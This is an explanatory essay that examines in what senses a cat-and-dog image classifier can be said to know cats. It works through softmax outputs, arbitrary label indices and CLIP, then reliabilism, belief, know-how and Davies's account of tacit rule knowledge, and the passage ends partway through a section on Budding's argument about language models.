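# Whether an image classifier knows the categories it sorts images into

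## What an image classifier does, and four things that knowing a category can mean

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of categories. An online shop can use one to sort product photographs into shirts, coats and sandals. Nearly all current classifiers are artificial neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using example pictures. They sort many collections of photographs about as accurately as people do, and people readily say that such a program knows what a cat is, or simply that it knows cats.

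That description could be right in one sense and wrong in another. Philosophers distinguish knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something, and neither is quite the same as having a concept. A person who knows cats usually has all of these, so the differences rarely matter in ordinary talk. They matter for a classifier because engineers train it for one task, and success at that task doesn't guarantee the rest. A network that sorts photographs into two categories, "cat" and "dog", helps to show the differences.

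### From photograph to answer

An image classifier is trained on labelled images, such as a few thousand photographs that someone has marked "cat" or "dog". The computer represents each photograph as a grid of numbers that record how bright each point is in each colour, and the classifier's neural network passes these numbers through layers of simple units. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) describes each unit as taking a weighted sum of the incoming numbers, then applying an activation function to that sum before passing the result to the next layer.

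The numbers that a layer outputs are its features. They emerge from training rather than being chosen by engineers. Freiesleben reports from earlier work that the early layers of trained image networks still closely resemble the edge detectors that engineers design by hand, and that some later units become active when the picture contains more complex things, such as wheels or grass. Experiments are needed to find out whether the late features of a cat-and-dog network track ears and muzzles or sofas and lawns.

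The last layer turns the features into one raw score per category. It multiplies each feature by a weight that belongs to the category, adds up the results and adds a constant. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, works this through for a picture of only four pixels and three categories (cat, chicken and dog), which already takes twelve weights and three constants. Raw scores can be any numbers at all, negative ones included. A formula called softmax converts them into positive numbers that sum to one:

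$$p_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_q}}$$

Here $s_j$ is the raw score of category $j$, $q$ is the number of categories, and $p_j$ is the number users usually read as the probability of category $j$.

Suppose a photograph of a tabby on a windowsill gets raw scores of 3.0 for cat and 0.0 for dog. Then $e^{3.0}$ is about 20.1 and $e^{0.0}$ is exactly 1, and they add up to about 21.1. Softmax gives 20.1/21.1, or about 95 per cent, for cat and 1/21.1, or about 5 per cent, for dog. The classifier's answer is the category with the highest number, which here is "cat". Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so a program that needs only the answer can skip the formula and pick the highest raw score.

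The percentages depend only on the gap between the scores. Raw scores of 13.0 and 10.0 would also give 95 and 5 per cent, because adding the same amount to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. The two percentages always sum to 100, even for a photograph of a teapot, which is neither a cat nor a dog. An output of 95 per cent does not guarantee that the classifier is right on 95 of every 100 such photographs. Engineers call that match between percentages and actual success calibration, and they have to check it on images that they kept out of the training.

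Training uses the same percentages. For each image, the procedure compares the output with a target, which is 1 for the category that someone marked and 0 for the other. It also computes a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the share that the marked category received. If the windowsill photograph is marked "cat", the penalty is about 0.05. If someone has mistakenly marked it "dog", the penalty is about 3.05. The procedure then shifts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty. Dive into Deep Learning shows that the push on each raw score is equal in size to the gap between output and target, so the "dog" marking pushes about twenty times as hard as the "cat" marking would, and in the opposite direction. Training repeats this correction a very large number of times.

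### A position in a list

This arithmetic doesn't use the word "cat". The target for a cat picture is (1, 0) and the target for a dog picture is (0, 1), so each target marks a position in a list of two. Dive into Deep Learning calls the numbers programmers give to unordered categories "arbitrary names". If T-shirts are 1 and ankle boots are 10, for example, 5.5 doesn't stand for a photograph halfway between them.

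The numbers are arbitrary, as the software shows. The standard image-loading routine in PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, sorts the names of the user's training folders alphabetically and numbers them from zero (*Source code for torchvision.datasets.folder*). The documentation's example has folders called "dog" and "cat", so cats get 0 and dogs get 1. The training procedure then receives a series of pairs, each made up of an image and a number. If the cat folder were renamed "aardvark" and the dog folder "zebra", the numbers would stay the same, and a training run with the same starting weights and the same order of images would produce exactly the same network.

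The words come back only at the very end. In a sample program in the documentation of PyTorch, softmax and a search for the highest value yield a position, and a further line of code looks up the word at that position in a separate list. Now swap the two words in the list. Every weight, feature and score stays the same, and the windowsill photograph still gets 95 per cent in the first position, but the screen shows "dog". A classifier that gave the right word for 97 photographs in 100 now gives the wrong one for 97, and nothing inside the network has changed. Whatever the network acquired in training, it did not include which word goes with which pile. (What ties the first output to cats, once the word is gone, is a separate question.)

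Published collections of images follow the same pattern. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (OpenAI, 2021) reports that the vast majority of standard collections label each image with just a number and keep a separate file that matches the numbers to English names. The released versions of two collections, one of flowers and one of German traffic signs, appeared to lack this file. Ordinary training doesn't need the names, so an engineer could build a good flower classifier from such a collection without knowing what any of the flowers are called.

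The OpenAI team minded because its own system, CLIP, does use the names. CLIP is a vision-language model, trained on images together with the texts that accompanied them. One of its two networks turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a text. At each training step CLIP receives 32,768 image-text pairs, and training adjusts both networks so that the numbers for each image become more similar to those for its own text and less similar to those for all the other texts. To sort cats from dogs, an engineer writes two sentences, "A photo of a cat." and "A photo of a dog.", and CLIP computes how similar the image is to each. Softmax then converts the scaled similarities into percentages. *Generative Models* (2026) still describes the matching this way, with the sentence about the cat and a real cat photograph close together in one shared space. In the ordinary classifier,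 training fixes a separate set of final weights for each position in the list, whereas CLIP's text network computes those weights from the name.

Here the swap has a different outcome, because the cat photograph still matches the sentence about the cat when the two sentences trade places. Changing the words does change the scores, sometimes by a lot. The team found that the text network could just as well treat the bare word "boxer" as meaning an athlete, though in a collection of pet photographs it means a breed of dog. *Prompting Scientific Names for Zero-Shot Species Recognition* (2023) tested OpenCLIP, an openly available version of the system, on two collections of species photographs, first with scientific names and then with common English ones. The common names roughly doubled accuracy on one collection and raised it about fivefold on the other. The photographs were the same in both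 conditions, so the gain came from the names alone. The paper attributes it to the absence of the scientific names from the training texts.

### Category, label and concept

The word "cat" can refer to a category, a label or a concept. The category is the class of animals in the world, regardless of who or what sorts them. The label is the name people attach to a training image or to one of the classifier's outputs, and "chat" or "class 0" would work just as well. The concept is the mental or internal representation a thinker uses to think of the category. Much writing on classifiers does not distinguish these three. In *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, which compares how people and machines sort images, Mueller (2020) notes that a label usually refers to a set of things that people treat as equivalent, and that researchers call such sets categories, classes or, more generally, concepts.

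The swap in the word list changed only the labels, not the cats in the photographs or anyone's concept of a cat.

Categories and labels also fail to match in collections that researchers commonly use. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and many classifiers train on a set of 1,000 categories from it. As Mueller points out, the set has labels for more than 100 types of dog but none for dogs in general. A great many of the training photographs show dogs. Two categories can also share a label. The CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, reports that ImageNet has two categories labelled "crane", one for the machines on building sites and one for the birds.

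Concepts are harder to pin down than either, partly because human concepts draw on so much that a photograph does not show. People count a dolphin as a mammal because of a biological theory, although it looks like a fish. A hunting dog is a dog that points or retrieves, and a pet is a tame animal that someone keeps at home. Mueller takes examples like these from research on human categorisation, and warns that a classifier's groups may resemble human categories because people chose the categories and labelled the training images, whatever goes on inside the network. The first output could therefore go with cats whether or not anything inside the network counts as a concept.

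### Four readings of "it knows cats"

Someone who says that the classifier knows cats may mean that it knows *that the windowsill photograph shows a cat*. This is knowledge of a fact. To have it, the classifier must take it to be true that the photograph shows a cat, and must be right by more than luck. People often know facts of this kind without having any skill at telling the categories apart. If a gamekeeper tells a friend that the animal on a wall is a stoat, the friend knows that it is a stoat, even if she can't tell a stoat from a weasel on her own.

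The walker lacks knowledge of how to do something. For the classifier, the claim is that it knows *how to tell cats from dogs*, and the test is whether it correctly sorts the photographs it is likely to be given far more often than guessing would. It is possible to have this knowledge without knowing the particular fact. A vet with her eyes shut still knows how to tell a cat from a dog, but doesn't know which of the two has just come into the room.

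Skill at sorting may rest on a rule or on a list of separate cases. A postman who has learned, house by house, which animal lives where can sort every animal on his round correctly from a memorized list of addresses, without a rule for cats. A classifier has *tacit knowledge of a rule for cats* if the rule corresponds to an internal structure that causes the classifier's answers, even though nobody wrote the rule into the network. The test is whether the same structure causes the answers on many different cats, so that damaging it would spoil those answers together. Small children who say "mouses" and "foots" seem to have a rule of this sort for English plurals, though they could not state it and have no concept of a plural.

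Finally, the claim may be that the classifier has *the concept of a cat*. People have long disputed what concepts are, and Freiesleben avoids the dispute by asking what a concept does for its owner. Someone who has learned a concept can decide fairly competently whether it applies to something, and can also use it in certain tasks. A workable test in that spirit is whether whatever does the sorting also serves other purposes, such as working out that a cat is an animal, that a kitten will grow into a cat, and that a china cat will not need feeding. A man who lost his sight after a lifetime with cats passes easily, though he can no longer sort photographs. He can still recognize a cat by its purr and fur, so he keeps the first of Freiesleben's two abilities and has lost only one way of exercising it.

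Freiesleben also stresses that people learn concepts more or less well. His example is a child who can add positive numbers but makes mistakes when one is negative. A child can also partly learn the concept of a cat. A two-year-old may point to the right animal nearly every time and still be surprised to hear that a kitten will grow into a cat.

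## Knowing that an image shows a cat

The windowsill photograph shows a tabby, and the classifier's answer is "cat". A short argument leads from there to the conclusion that the classifier knows a fact:

1. The answer "cat" is true.
2. A process that is mostly right produced the answer.
3. A true belief that a mostly right process produced is knowledge.
4. So the classifier knows that the photograph shows a cat.

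It is easy to grant that the classifier's answer is true, provided that its first output really stands for cats. It is harder to grant that the answer is a belief, but the argument needs this assumption because line 3 uses the word "belief" and no earlier line does. The conclusion also depends on which process one rates for reliability. And many philosophers deny that a good record of true beliefs is enough for knowledge.

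### Reliability in place of reasons

On the traditional analysis, a person knows that something is so if she believes it, it is true, and she is justified in believing it. Justification is required so that lucky guesses, such as a correct bet that the next card is a queen, don't count as knowledge.

In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that a justified true belief can still be right by luck. *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?* (Thalmann, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Vienna, gives the example of Mira, who hears a nightingale's song in a park and concludes that one is nearby. The song comes from somebody's phone, but a real nightingale happens to be sitting behind a shrub. Her belief is true and her evidence is good, yet few people would say that she knows a nightingale is nearby.

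Some philosophers responded by setting stricter requirements for the believer's own reasons, while others looked at how the belief was formed. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, noted that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization often produce false beliefs, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning produce mostly true ones. He proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process caused it, which became the central idea of reliabilism. The process need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false, and Goldman thought the ordinary notion of justification was too vague to set an exact threshold for reliability. Justification also comes in degrees. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat from thirty yards is better justified in believing it is a mountain goat than someone who glimpses it from far away.

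On Goldman's theory, a person's belief can be justified even if she can't say what justifies it. She may have forgotten long ago where she learned something, but if the source was good and her memory is sound, the belief is still justified. This makes the theory attractive to anyone who wants to credit a classifier with knowledge, because a network has no evidence to cite, but its reliability can be measured by its error rate.

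Line 3 of the argument is close to the simplest reliabilist account of knowledge, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* states it. Goldman, however, allowed that knowledge might require more than justified true belief. To see why, suppose that the tabby in the windowsill photograph is asleep under a blanket with only its tail showing, and that the features that raise the cat score come from a cat-shaped cushion beside it. The answer "cat" is true and the classifier is usually right, but this time it is right by luck, as Mira was.

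An earlier paper, Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, has a condition that deals with the cushion. A person knows something by perception only if she can tell the actual situation apart from the relevant situations in which her belief would be false. Take the tabby away, leave the cushion, and the answer would still be "cat". (Which situations are relevant is a long story involving fake barns and painted mules, and it depends on the contrast set.)

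Goldman also wanted the ability to have the right kind of history. His example is Sam, who can't tell Judy from her twin, Trudy. One day a bump on the head makes Sam sensitive to a mole over the left eye, and on the same day Judy happens to develop one. From then on Sam identifies the twins correctly, but Goldman doubted that he knows which is which. He suggested, without much confidence, that the ability should come from experience with the things being told apart. A trained classifier meets this condition fairly well, since its weights come from thousands of pictures of cats and dogs. A network with randomly chosen weights that happened to sort cats correctly would be in Sam's position.

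### Is the answer a belief?

A classifier outputs a pair of percentages, which raises the question of whether it has beliefs at all. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the account of belief that most readily includes machines. In "True Believers" (1981) and later work, he described a way of predicting behaviour that he called the intentional stance. One treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expects it to act accordingly. Chess players do this when they expect a chess program to take an undefended queen, and they don't need to know anything about its code. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail has beliefs, and there is no further inner fact to discover.

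Anyone can take this stance towards the cat-and-dog classifier, but it adds very little. "It believes that this is a cat" predicts the answer "cat", but so does "engineers built it to output 'cat' for pictures of cats", which doesn't mention belief. With a chess program, beliefs and wants together predict moves in positions that nobody has seen before. The classifier does only one kind of thing, which a description of its purpose already covers.

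Dennett thought that a thermostat believes very little. The same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if connected to other equipment, so hardly anything about it ties its states to the temperature of a room. A device with more kinds of sensor and more things to do would suit fewer other surroundings, so its states would have a more definite subject. Dennett saw no sharp line between the thermostat and a person. Judged by its inputs, an image network ranks far above the thermostat, because its weights fit pictures of animals and would be useless for regulating trains. It may rank below the thermostat in its outputs, because it doesn't switch anything on as a thermostat does.

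A stricter view puts more weight on what a state leads to. As Thalmann puts the traditional idea, to believe something is to take it to be the case and to be disposed to rely on it in reasoning and action. What a belief leads to then depends on what else the person believes and wants. A woman who believes that there is a cat on her windowsill will shut the window if she is allergic, and will run outside if her own cat is missing. Nothing comparable happens in the classifier, whose run ends once the word is on the screen. Wiring the output to a cat flap would make little difference, because the flap would open at every "cat" and the answer would still not combine with anything else.

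Thalmann goes further, holding that it is a category mistake to apply the traditional analysis unchanged to a neural network, because philosophers framed belief and justification with conscious human subjects in mind. That seems hasty, since Goldman credits animals and young children with justified beliefs, though they have no views about where their beliefs come from. A cat that has seen a mouse go behind the stove will wait there if it is hungry but may not if it has just eaten, so its behavior depends on both what it has seen and what it wants. This is a better reason for distinguishing the cat from the classifier than the fact that philosophers had humans in mind, and it leaves open that some other machine might have beliefs.

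Thalmann also takes a weaker reading from Bayesian philosophers, who think of belief as a matter of degree and hold that a rational person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and change in a fixed way as evidence comes in. On this reading, an output of 95 per cent for cat is a fairly strong belief that the picture shows a cat. But the classifier divides its 100 per cent between cat and dog alone, whereas a person who is 95 per cent sure that she sees a cat leaves 5 per cent for everything else it could be. The classifier's 95 per cent is therefore at most a degree of belief that the picture shows a cat, given that it shows either a cat or a dog.

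### Which process has to be mostly right?

Suppose, even so, that a classifier's answer is a belief. Suppose also that the classifier is right on 98 per cent of photographs and 60 per cent of drawings, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Its users send it nine photographs for every drawing, so it is right on 94.2 per cent of the images it receives. One user sends a pencil drawing of a cat, and the classifier answers "cat".

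Whether that answer seems to count as knowledge depends on how we describe the process that produced it. If the process is sorting images, it is right more than nine times in ten, and the answer looks like a good candidate for knowledge. If the process is sorting drawings, it is not much better than tossing a coin. Both descriptions fit the same event. The broad description also has an odd consequence: if half the images were drawings, overall accuracy would fall to 79 per cent, and the classifier could lose its knowledge that a photograph shows a cat just because people had started sending in more drawings.

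Philosophers call this the generality problem. Goldman raised it against his own view in 1979, when he noted that one can describe a process so narrowly that it happens only once, and is then either always right or always wrong. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed the point in 1998 with an example, which Thalmann retells, in which Smith sees a maple and believes that it is one. His process could be described as vision, vision in good light, or recognizing maples on sunny afternoons, and each may have a different success rate. Goldman's first answer was that people ordinarily describe such processes broadly, though he couldn't say exactly how broadly. He also suggested that a process should accept inputs with any content, which rules out "believe whatever the Pope asserts" but doesn't settle whether a classifier's inputs should be described as images or as drawings.

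Goldman's 1976 paper is more helpful because it includes a case about dogs. Oscar sees a dachshund in a field and believes it is a dog. Wolves also visit the field, and Oscar would mistake one for a dog. Goldman insists that Oscar still knows the dachshund is a dog. Oscar says "dog" because of its long body and droopy ears, which are nothing like the features that would mislead him in a wolf. A possible mistake keeps a belief from being knowledge only if it would result from the same appearance, or from one that differs only in ways that play no part in producing the belief.

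We can apply the same rule to the imaginary classifier. Suppose fur texture raises the cat score in photographs, while outlines determine it in drawings, which have no fur texture. Failures on drawings then don't count against the classifier's reliability on photographs, and it makes sense to rate the two separately, at 98 and 60 per cent. If outlines determine the score in both, the case for a single rating is much stronger. Engineers can test by experiment which features the classifier uses, which would be hard to do with Smith and his maple. The rule still leaves some vagueness, because features can overlap to any degree and somebody has to decide how much overlap makes one process.

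Even a settled process can have more than one success rate. Suppose the classifier is right on 98 per cent of cat photographs and 98 per cent of dog photographs, and a dogs' home runs it on 1,000 photographs, 10 of cats and 990 of dogs. It will label about 10 cats and about 20 dogs "cat". It is right on about 980 photographs overall, but about two-thirds of its "cat" answers are false. Anyone who wants to know whether a particular photograph labelled "cat" shows a cat needs the second figure. So line 2 of the argument can be true of the classifier's answers in general but false of the answer "cat" in the place where people are using it.

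### The parrot that says "red"

Many devices are reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, David Armstrong compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. Goldman considered electric-eye doors, which people like to say "know" when someone is coming. He treated this as a figure of speech, but he thought a good account of knowledge should make sense of it. He thought his theory did so because the door can distinguish something from nothing. It would be much odder to say that the door has adequate evidence.

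Wilfrid Sellars argued in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) that to call something knowledge is to place it in the "space of reasons", where people justify what they say. A shop assistant who reports that a tie is green knows it only if he also understands that such reports, made in that kind of light, are good evidence that a tie is green.

Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas, makes the point with a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red, as dependably as any person would. When a person says "That's red", it follows that the object is coloured and that it isn't green. If someone asks her whether the lamp is throwing a red light, she may have to take her statement back. The parrot has no reasons for its squawk and doesn't use it as a reason for anything else it does. Brandom also mentions iron, which responds very reliably to damp by rusting,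 without applying any concept of dampness.

Softmax divides 100 per cent among all the outputs, so a higher share for "cat" leaves less for "dog". A defender of the classifier might say this is a little like knowing that cats aren't dogs. But a network with the outputs "cat" and "animal" would make them compete in the same way, although every cat is an animal. The exclusion comes from the arithmetic, so the parrot comparison seems fair on this point.

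Brandom accepts that someone can know a particular thing without being able to give a reason for it. For example, he accepts that a worker who sorts newly hatched chicks may know which are male even if she can't say how she tells. She can still give and ask for reasons about other things, including what being male amounts to. He objects that reliabilists generalize from cases like hers to creatures that never give or ask for reasons.

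Reliabilists reply that many such creatures plainly know things. Goldman considered requiring that a believer also have a reliably formed belief about where her belief came from, but rejected the idea partly because animals and young children would fail the requirement. Ernest Sosa keeps part of each view by distinguishing two grades of knowledge. Animal knowledge is a belief that is true because of the believer's competence, as an archer's shot may hit the target because of her skill rather than a lucky gust. Reflective knowledge also requires a competent view of how far one's own belief can be trusted, which Sellars's shop assistant has. On Sosa's account, a creature without reasons can still have animal knowledge, but the answer prompted by the cushion wouldn't qualify even as that.

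This helps the classifier's case less than it may seem to, because animal knowledge is still a kind of belief. Brandom would add that a state from which nothing follows isn't a belief, so the parrot doesn't have animal knowledge either. The dispute over reasons therefore raises again the earlier question of what effects the classifier's answer has.

Another well-known objection to reliabilism is weaker against image classifiers than one would expect. Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no reason to think so. Through it, Norman comes to believe that the president is in New York. To most people the belief seems arbitrary, even though its source is reliable. Goldman had already added the condition that a belief is not justified if the believer had another reliable process available that would have led him to drop it. Norman could have asked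 himself why he held the belief, found no reason, and dropped it. A plain classifier has no second process, so it meets the condition by default, as a small baby might.

Engineers can add a check on whether a classifier's answer is well supported. Thalmann describes the "epistemic classifiers" of Virani, Iyer and Yang (2019), which compare each new image with the training images nearest to it, both as raw input and in the network's internal layers. The system adds the label "I know" if those neighbours clearly support the answer, "I may know" if their support is mixed, and "I don't know" if they give no proper support. A teapot should get "I don't know", even if its cat score is 95 per cent. This is a modest step towards what Sosa calls reflective knowledge, though a follower of Sellars would say that the check is just another mechanism like the classifier, and that the engineers wrote the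 "I" in its labels.

### The classifier as an instrument

Thalmann concludes that a neural network is best seen as an instrument. Its outputs can carry knowledge, but the competence belongs mainly to the practice of the people who train, test and correct it. He draws on the philosopher Juan Durán, who in 2025 defended a version of reliabilism for algorithms. Durán assesses everything from the formulation of the problem to the use of the finished program. He asks whether the program performs stably, whether it builds on accepted theories and concepts of the field, and whether other people have replicated, criticised and supervised the work. Goldman had tentatively limited belief-forming processes to the believer's nervous system in 1979, whereas Durán includes the whole laboratory, with the trained network as one part of the reliable process.

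The thesis supports this with the notorious example of a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate "criminal" from "non-criminal" faces. Given one photograph of each kind, it ranked the "criminal" one higher about 95 per cent of the time. Thalmann and Durán object that no accepted body of science links facial features to crime, so nobody is entitled to believe the network's answers, however well it scores. The objection is sound, but it isn't a strong argument against ordinary reliabilism. Goldman could have rejected the network simply because a good score on one collection of photographs is weak evidence that a process would be right elsewhere. The worry is also much smaller for cats, because anyone can check the answer by looking.

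In a TLS review (2025) of a book by the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell compares language models with libraries. Summerfield believes that such models know more than any human being, and Mitchell replies that it would be strange to say this of the Library of Congress. "Knowing" is a word for minds, and people are quick to see a mind in anything that talks fluently. A cat-and-dog classifier doesn't talk, so fluency can't be why people say it knows cats, and Goldman's explanation of the electric-eye door fits better.

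The library comparison also fails in one respect. Every sentence in the library has a writer who may well have known that it was true. Suppose, however, that an automatic camera in a garden takes a photograph at three in the morning, and a classifier stores the word "cat" beside it while everyone is asleep. The engineers know that the classifier is usually right, but none of them has any belief about this photograph. When a biologist reads the word at eight, she learns that a cat came by, much as she might learn the temperature from a thermometer.

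The instrument view describes the situation at eight o'clock very well, but the situation at three o'clock is harder to describe. A defender of the view can say that nobody knows yet, or that the practice as a whole knows something that none of its members believes. Thalmann leans towards the second answer and suggests that knowledge may not always belong to a particular knower. The first answer seems better. It doesn't require a new kind of knower, and it loses nothing, since anyone can read the stored word.

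### What would decide between these positions

Suppose the network from the garden camera were built into a household robot with its weights unchanged. The robot steers around the cat and keeps the kitchen door shut when there is fish on the table, unless it has registered that the cat is out. The answer "cat", which the classifier alone only displays on a screen, now has effects that depend on what else the robot has registered and what it is trying to do. Anyone who ties belief to action and inference should be much readier to say that the robot believes there is a cat in the room, and a reliabilist can then count the belief as knowledge. Researchers can therefore investigate part of the disagreement by tracing where the answer goes in a system and what it combines with.

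The robot wouldn't satisfy Sellars or Brandom, because nobody can ask it to defend its answer or take it back. Whether a model that prints reasons for its answers does any better is a separate question. No test of the network will show whether they are right to require this, so the best evidence comes from cases that don't involve machines. Anyone who is sure that a one-year-old knows there is a cat on the windowsill, long before she can defend the claim, has a good reason to reject their requirement. But if they think the child merely responds to the cat, and will know such things only once she can talk about them, they have no reason to hold the robot to a lower standard.

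## Knowing how to sort, and tacit knowledge of a rule

A classifier that has no beliefs might still know how to tell cats from dogs. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle popularized the distinction between skill and knowledge of facts. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), he imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical tip he can think of. The opponent memorizes them all but still plays badly, because he doesn't see which tip fits the position or how to use it. More tips about when to use the first ones wouldn't help, since he would have to apply those sensibly too.

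Ryle concluded that intelligent action doesn't have to start with considering a rule. People can consider a rule well or badly, so if every intelligent act required considering a rule first, nobody could ever begin. Ryle gives the example of a clever cook who has never considered any general truths about cooking. Similarly, the fact that a classifier never consults a rule about animals doesn't rule out its knowing how to sort them.

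### Whether success at sorting is enough

Ryle still required more than success. Trainers can drill a circus seal until it performs complicated tricks perfectly, but he denied that this takes any intelligence. An army recruit who learns to shoot and read maps, by contrast, becomes a judge of his own performance. He learns what mistakes are and how to correct them, and can go on to teach himself.

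On this test the cat-and-dog classifier is closer to the seal. It is corrected during training, but the standard for those corrections comes from the labels on the images. If someone labelled every cat "dog" and every dog "cat", the same procedure would push the network just as steadily towards the wrong answers. Engineers usually leave the weights alone after training, so a classifier that labels a photograph of a spaniel "cat" today will do so again tomorrow, and nothing in it registers a mistake.

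The comparison is unfair in one way, because the seal repeats a fixed routine, whereas the classifier sorts photographs that didn't exist when its training ended. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, also argues that Ryle's sharp division between skills and habits fails once we distinguish senses that Ryle conflated, and that Ryle's argument about rules doesn't depend on the division.

The philosopher David Löwenstein, whose view *Thinking What One Is Doing* discusses, keeps the demand for self-assessment. He holds that know-how requires both a reliable ability and correct assessments of one's own performance. Those assessments use concepts, such as concepts of the kind of act and of how well it went, and he counts them as knowledge of facts. On this view, a classifier would need concepts before it could know how to sort anything. Paul Snowdon, in a later paper also titled *Knowing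 How and Knowing That*, questions the link between know-how and ability. He points out that the fact that know-how concerns practice doesn't show that it is a practical capacity. For example, a pianist with broken hands may still know how to play a sonata despite being unable to play it.

The demand for self-correction seems too strong for recognition. A man reading a map can catch a mistake halfway through, but recognizing a cat takes only a glance. Suppose a woman can tell her neighbour's identical twins apart but never finds out on any particular day whether she was right. She has no chance to correct herself, but it is still natural to say she knows how to tell them apart. Thalmann credits neural networks with a thin kind of know-how, which consists in performing well within the domain of their training. That seems right for the classifier. It lacks the recruit's ability to notice that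 things are going wrong, which matters as soon as its users send it a different kind of photograph.

### Three grades of knowing a rule

A network's skill at sorting images doesn't establish how it sorts them, or that it knows a rule for cats "implicitly". Ryle called it a "shuffle" when people said that good reasoners who had never studied logic knew its rules implicitly. He objected that someone could have all that implicit knowledge and still use it foolishly.

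In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies made the idea more definite by separating three grades of knowing a rule, an account that Budding (2025) applies to language models in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*. The weakest grade is conformity, which requires only that a system's behaviour match the rule. This requirement is very easy to meet. As Ronald de Sousa remarks in *Does the Eye Know Calculus?*, nobody wants to say that a soap bubble knows calculus, and nobody would seriously praise a man who falls over for his mastery of the laws of gravity.

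Explicit knowledge is the strongest grade. A system has it when it stores the rule as a statement and looks it up when needed, as older rule-based programs do. In the cat-and-dog program, only the list that matches positions to words works this way. Anyone can open the file and read that position 0 goes with "cat".

Tacit knowledge, where the rule corresponds to an internal cause of the behaviour, lies between the two. Ryle's objection doesn't apply to this version, because the internal structure itself applies the rule and isn't a statement that the network must then apply, well or badly.

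Tacit knowledge of a rule may still not deserve the word "knowledge". Budding grants that critics have reason to doubt whether such states are beliefs, or whether their owner has the concepts needed to state the rule, but she sets the dispute aside. A network whose internal structure leads it to label sofas "cat" would also, in Davies's sense, have tacit knowledge of the rule "sofa, cat", even though the rule is false. Davies's notion helps explain what a network does, but it does not show that the network is right.

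### Ears, pupils and quus

Budding's example is a network that sorts photographs of cats and dogs correctly. Suppose that in every photograph it has received, the cats have pointy ears and slit pupils, and the dogs have floppy ears and round pupils. This is a simplification, since Alsatians have pointy ears and a cat's pupils widen in dim light. The network then conforms equally well to the rule "pointy ears, cat; floppy ears, dog" and to the rule "slit pupils, cat; round pupils, dog".

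An engineer could test the rules against each other by painting slit pupils into a photograph of a floppy-eared spaniel. The ears rule predicts the label "dog" and the pupils rule predicts "cat". If the classifier labels the image "dog", the pupils rule no longer describes its behaviour.

The experiment shows that changing the pupils in this picture didn't change the output, so it does reveal something about causes. But it doesn't show how the network gets from the pixels to the score. A network with a single mechanism for ears would output "dog", but so would one with separate mechanisms for spaniels, beagles and poodles, or one that matched the picture to the most similar spaniel in its training set. An engineer who wanted to change how the network processes ears still wouldn't know which weights to alter.

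More doctored pictures would rule out more rules, but never all except one. W. V. Quine pressed a similar point in 1970 against Noam Chomsky, who held that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language. Many sets of grammatical rules fit the same speech, and Quine asked what could make one of them the set that guides the speaker. In 1982 Saul Kripke gave the problem its best-known form, using arithmetic. Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Her answers fit addition, but they also fit an operation that Kripke called "quus":

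$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If she now says that 68 plus 57 is 125, that rules out this operation, but a version with a higher threshold still fits everything she has said. Similarly, the rule "if it has pointy ears, it's a cat, unless there are two parrots in the picture" fits every test of the classifier that didn't involve two parrots.

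Kripke went further, arguing that even a full description of what goes on inside the woman wouldn't settle which operation she meant. A mechanism can malfunction, he reasoned, so describing what it does doesn't establish what it should do. Davies's account answers Quine's question by picking out the rule that has a matching cause inside the system, but it doesn't answer Kripke's. When the classifier calls a spaniel a cat, its internal structure explains why it gave that answer, but the answer is a mistake only by its users' standard.

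### Davies's conditions

Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge of a rule. Budding explains them with a small network that completes sentences about tourist sights with "Paris" or "Berlin".

The inputs and outputs must represent something, which Davies calls semantic description. The input sentences are about the Eiffel Tower or the Brandenburg Gate, and the outputs name cities. This description groups many differently worded sentences together because they all concern the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

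The main condition, causal systematicity, is that the processing inside the network follows the same grouping. A single component, the "causal common factor", must take the network from all the Eiffel Tower sentences to "Paris". A network that has memorized each sentence separately fails this condition even if it gives the same answers. An experimenter can tell the two networks apart because altering the common factor changes the answers to all the Eiffel Tower sentences, while altering one memorized link changes only one answer.

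Davies also required syntactic structure, meaning that inputs that belong together must share some physical property that determines how the network processes them. For example, the same pattern of activity might be present at the input whenever a sentence is about the Eiffel Tower.

Davies thought that connectionist networks, the family to which image classifiers belong, fail this last condition when they use distributed representations. In such a network, a word corresponds to a pattern spread over many units, and the pattern changes with context, so "coffee" has a different pattern in "drinking coffee" than in "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns have no property in common, nothing ensures that the same component handles both, so causal systematicity fails as well. This conclusion seems too harsh, because it puts a distributed network in the same class as a lookup table, although the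 network, unlike the table, can often handle a new sentence.

### Budding's argument for language models

Budding keeps the other two conditions but relaxes the one about syntactic structure. She argues that it is enough for the network to place inputs with similar meanings close together. Language models do this with an embedding layer, which turns words into lists of numbers, with similar lists for words of similar meaning.

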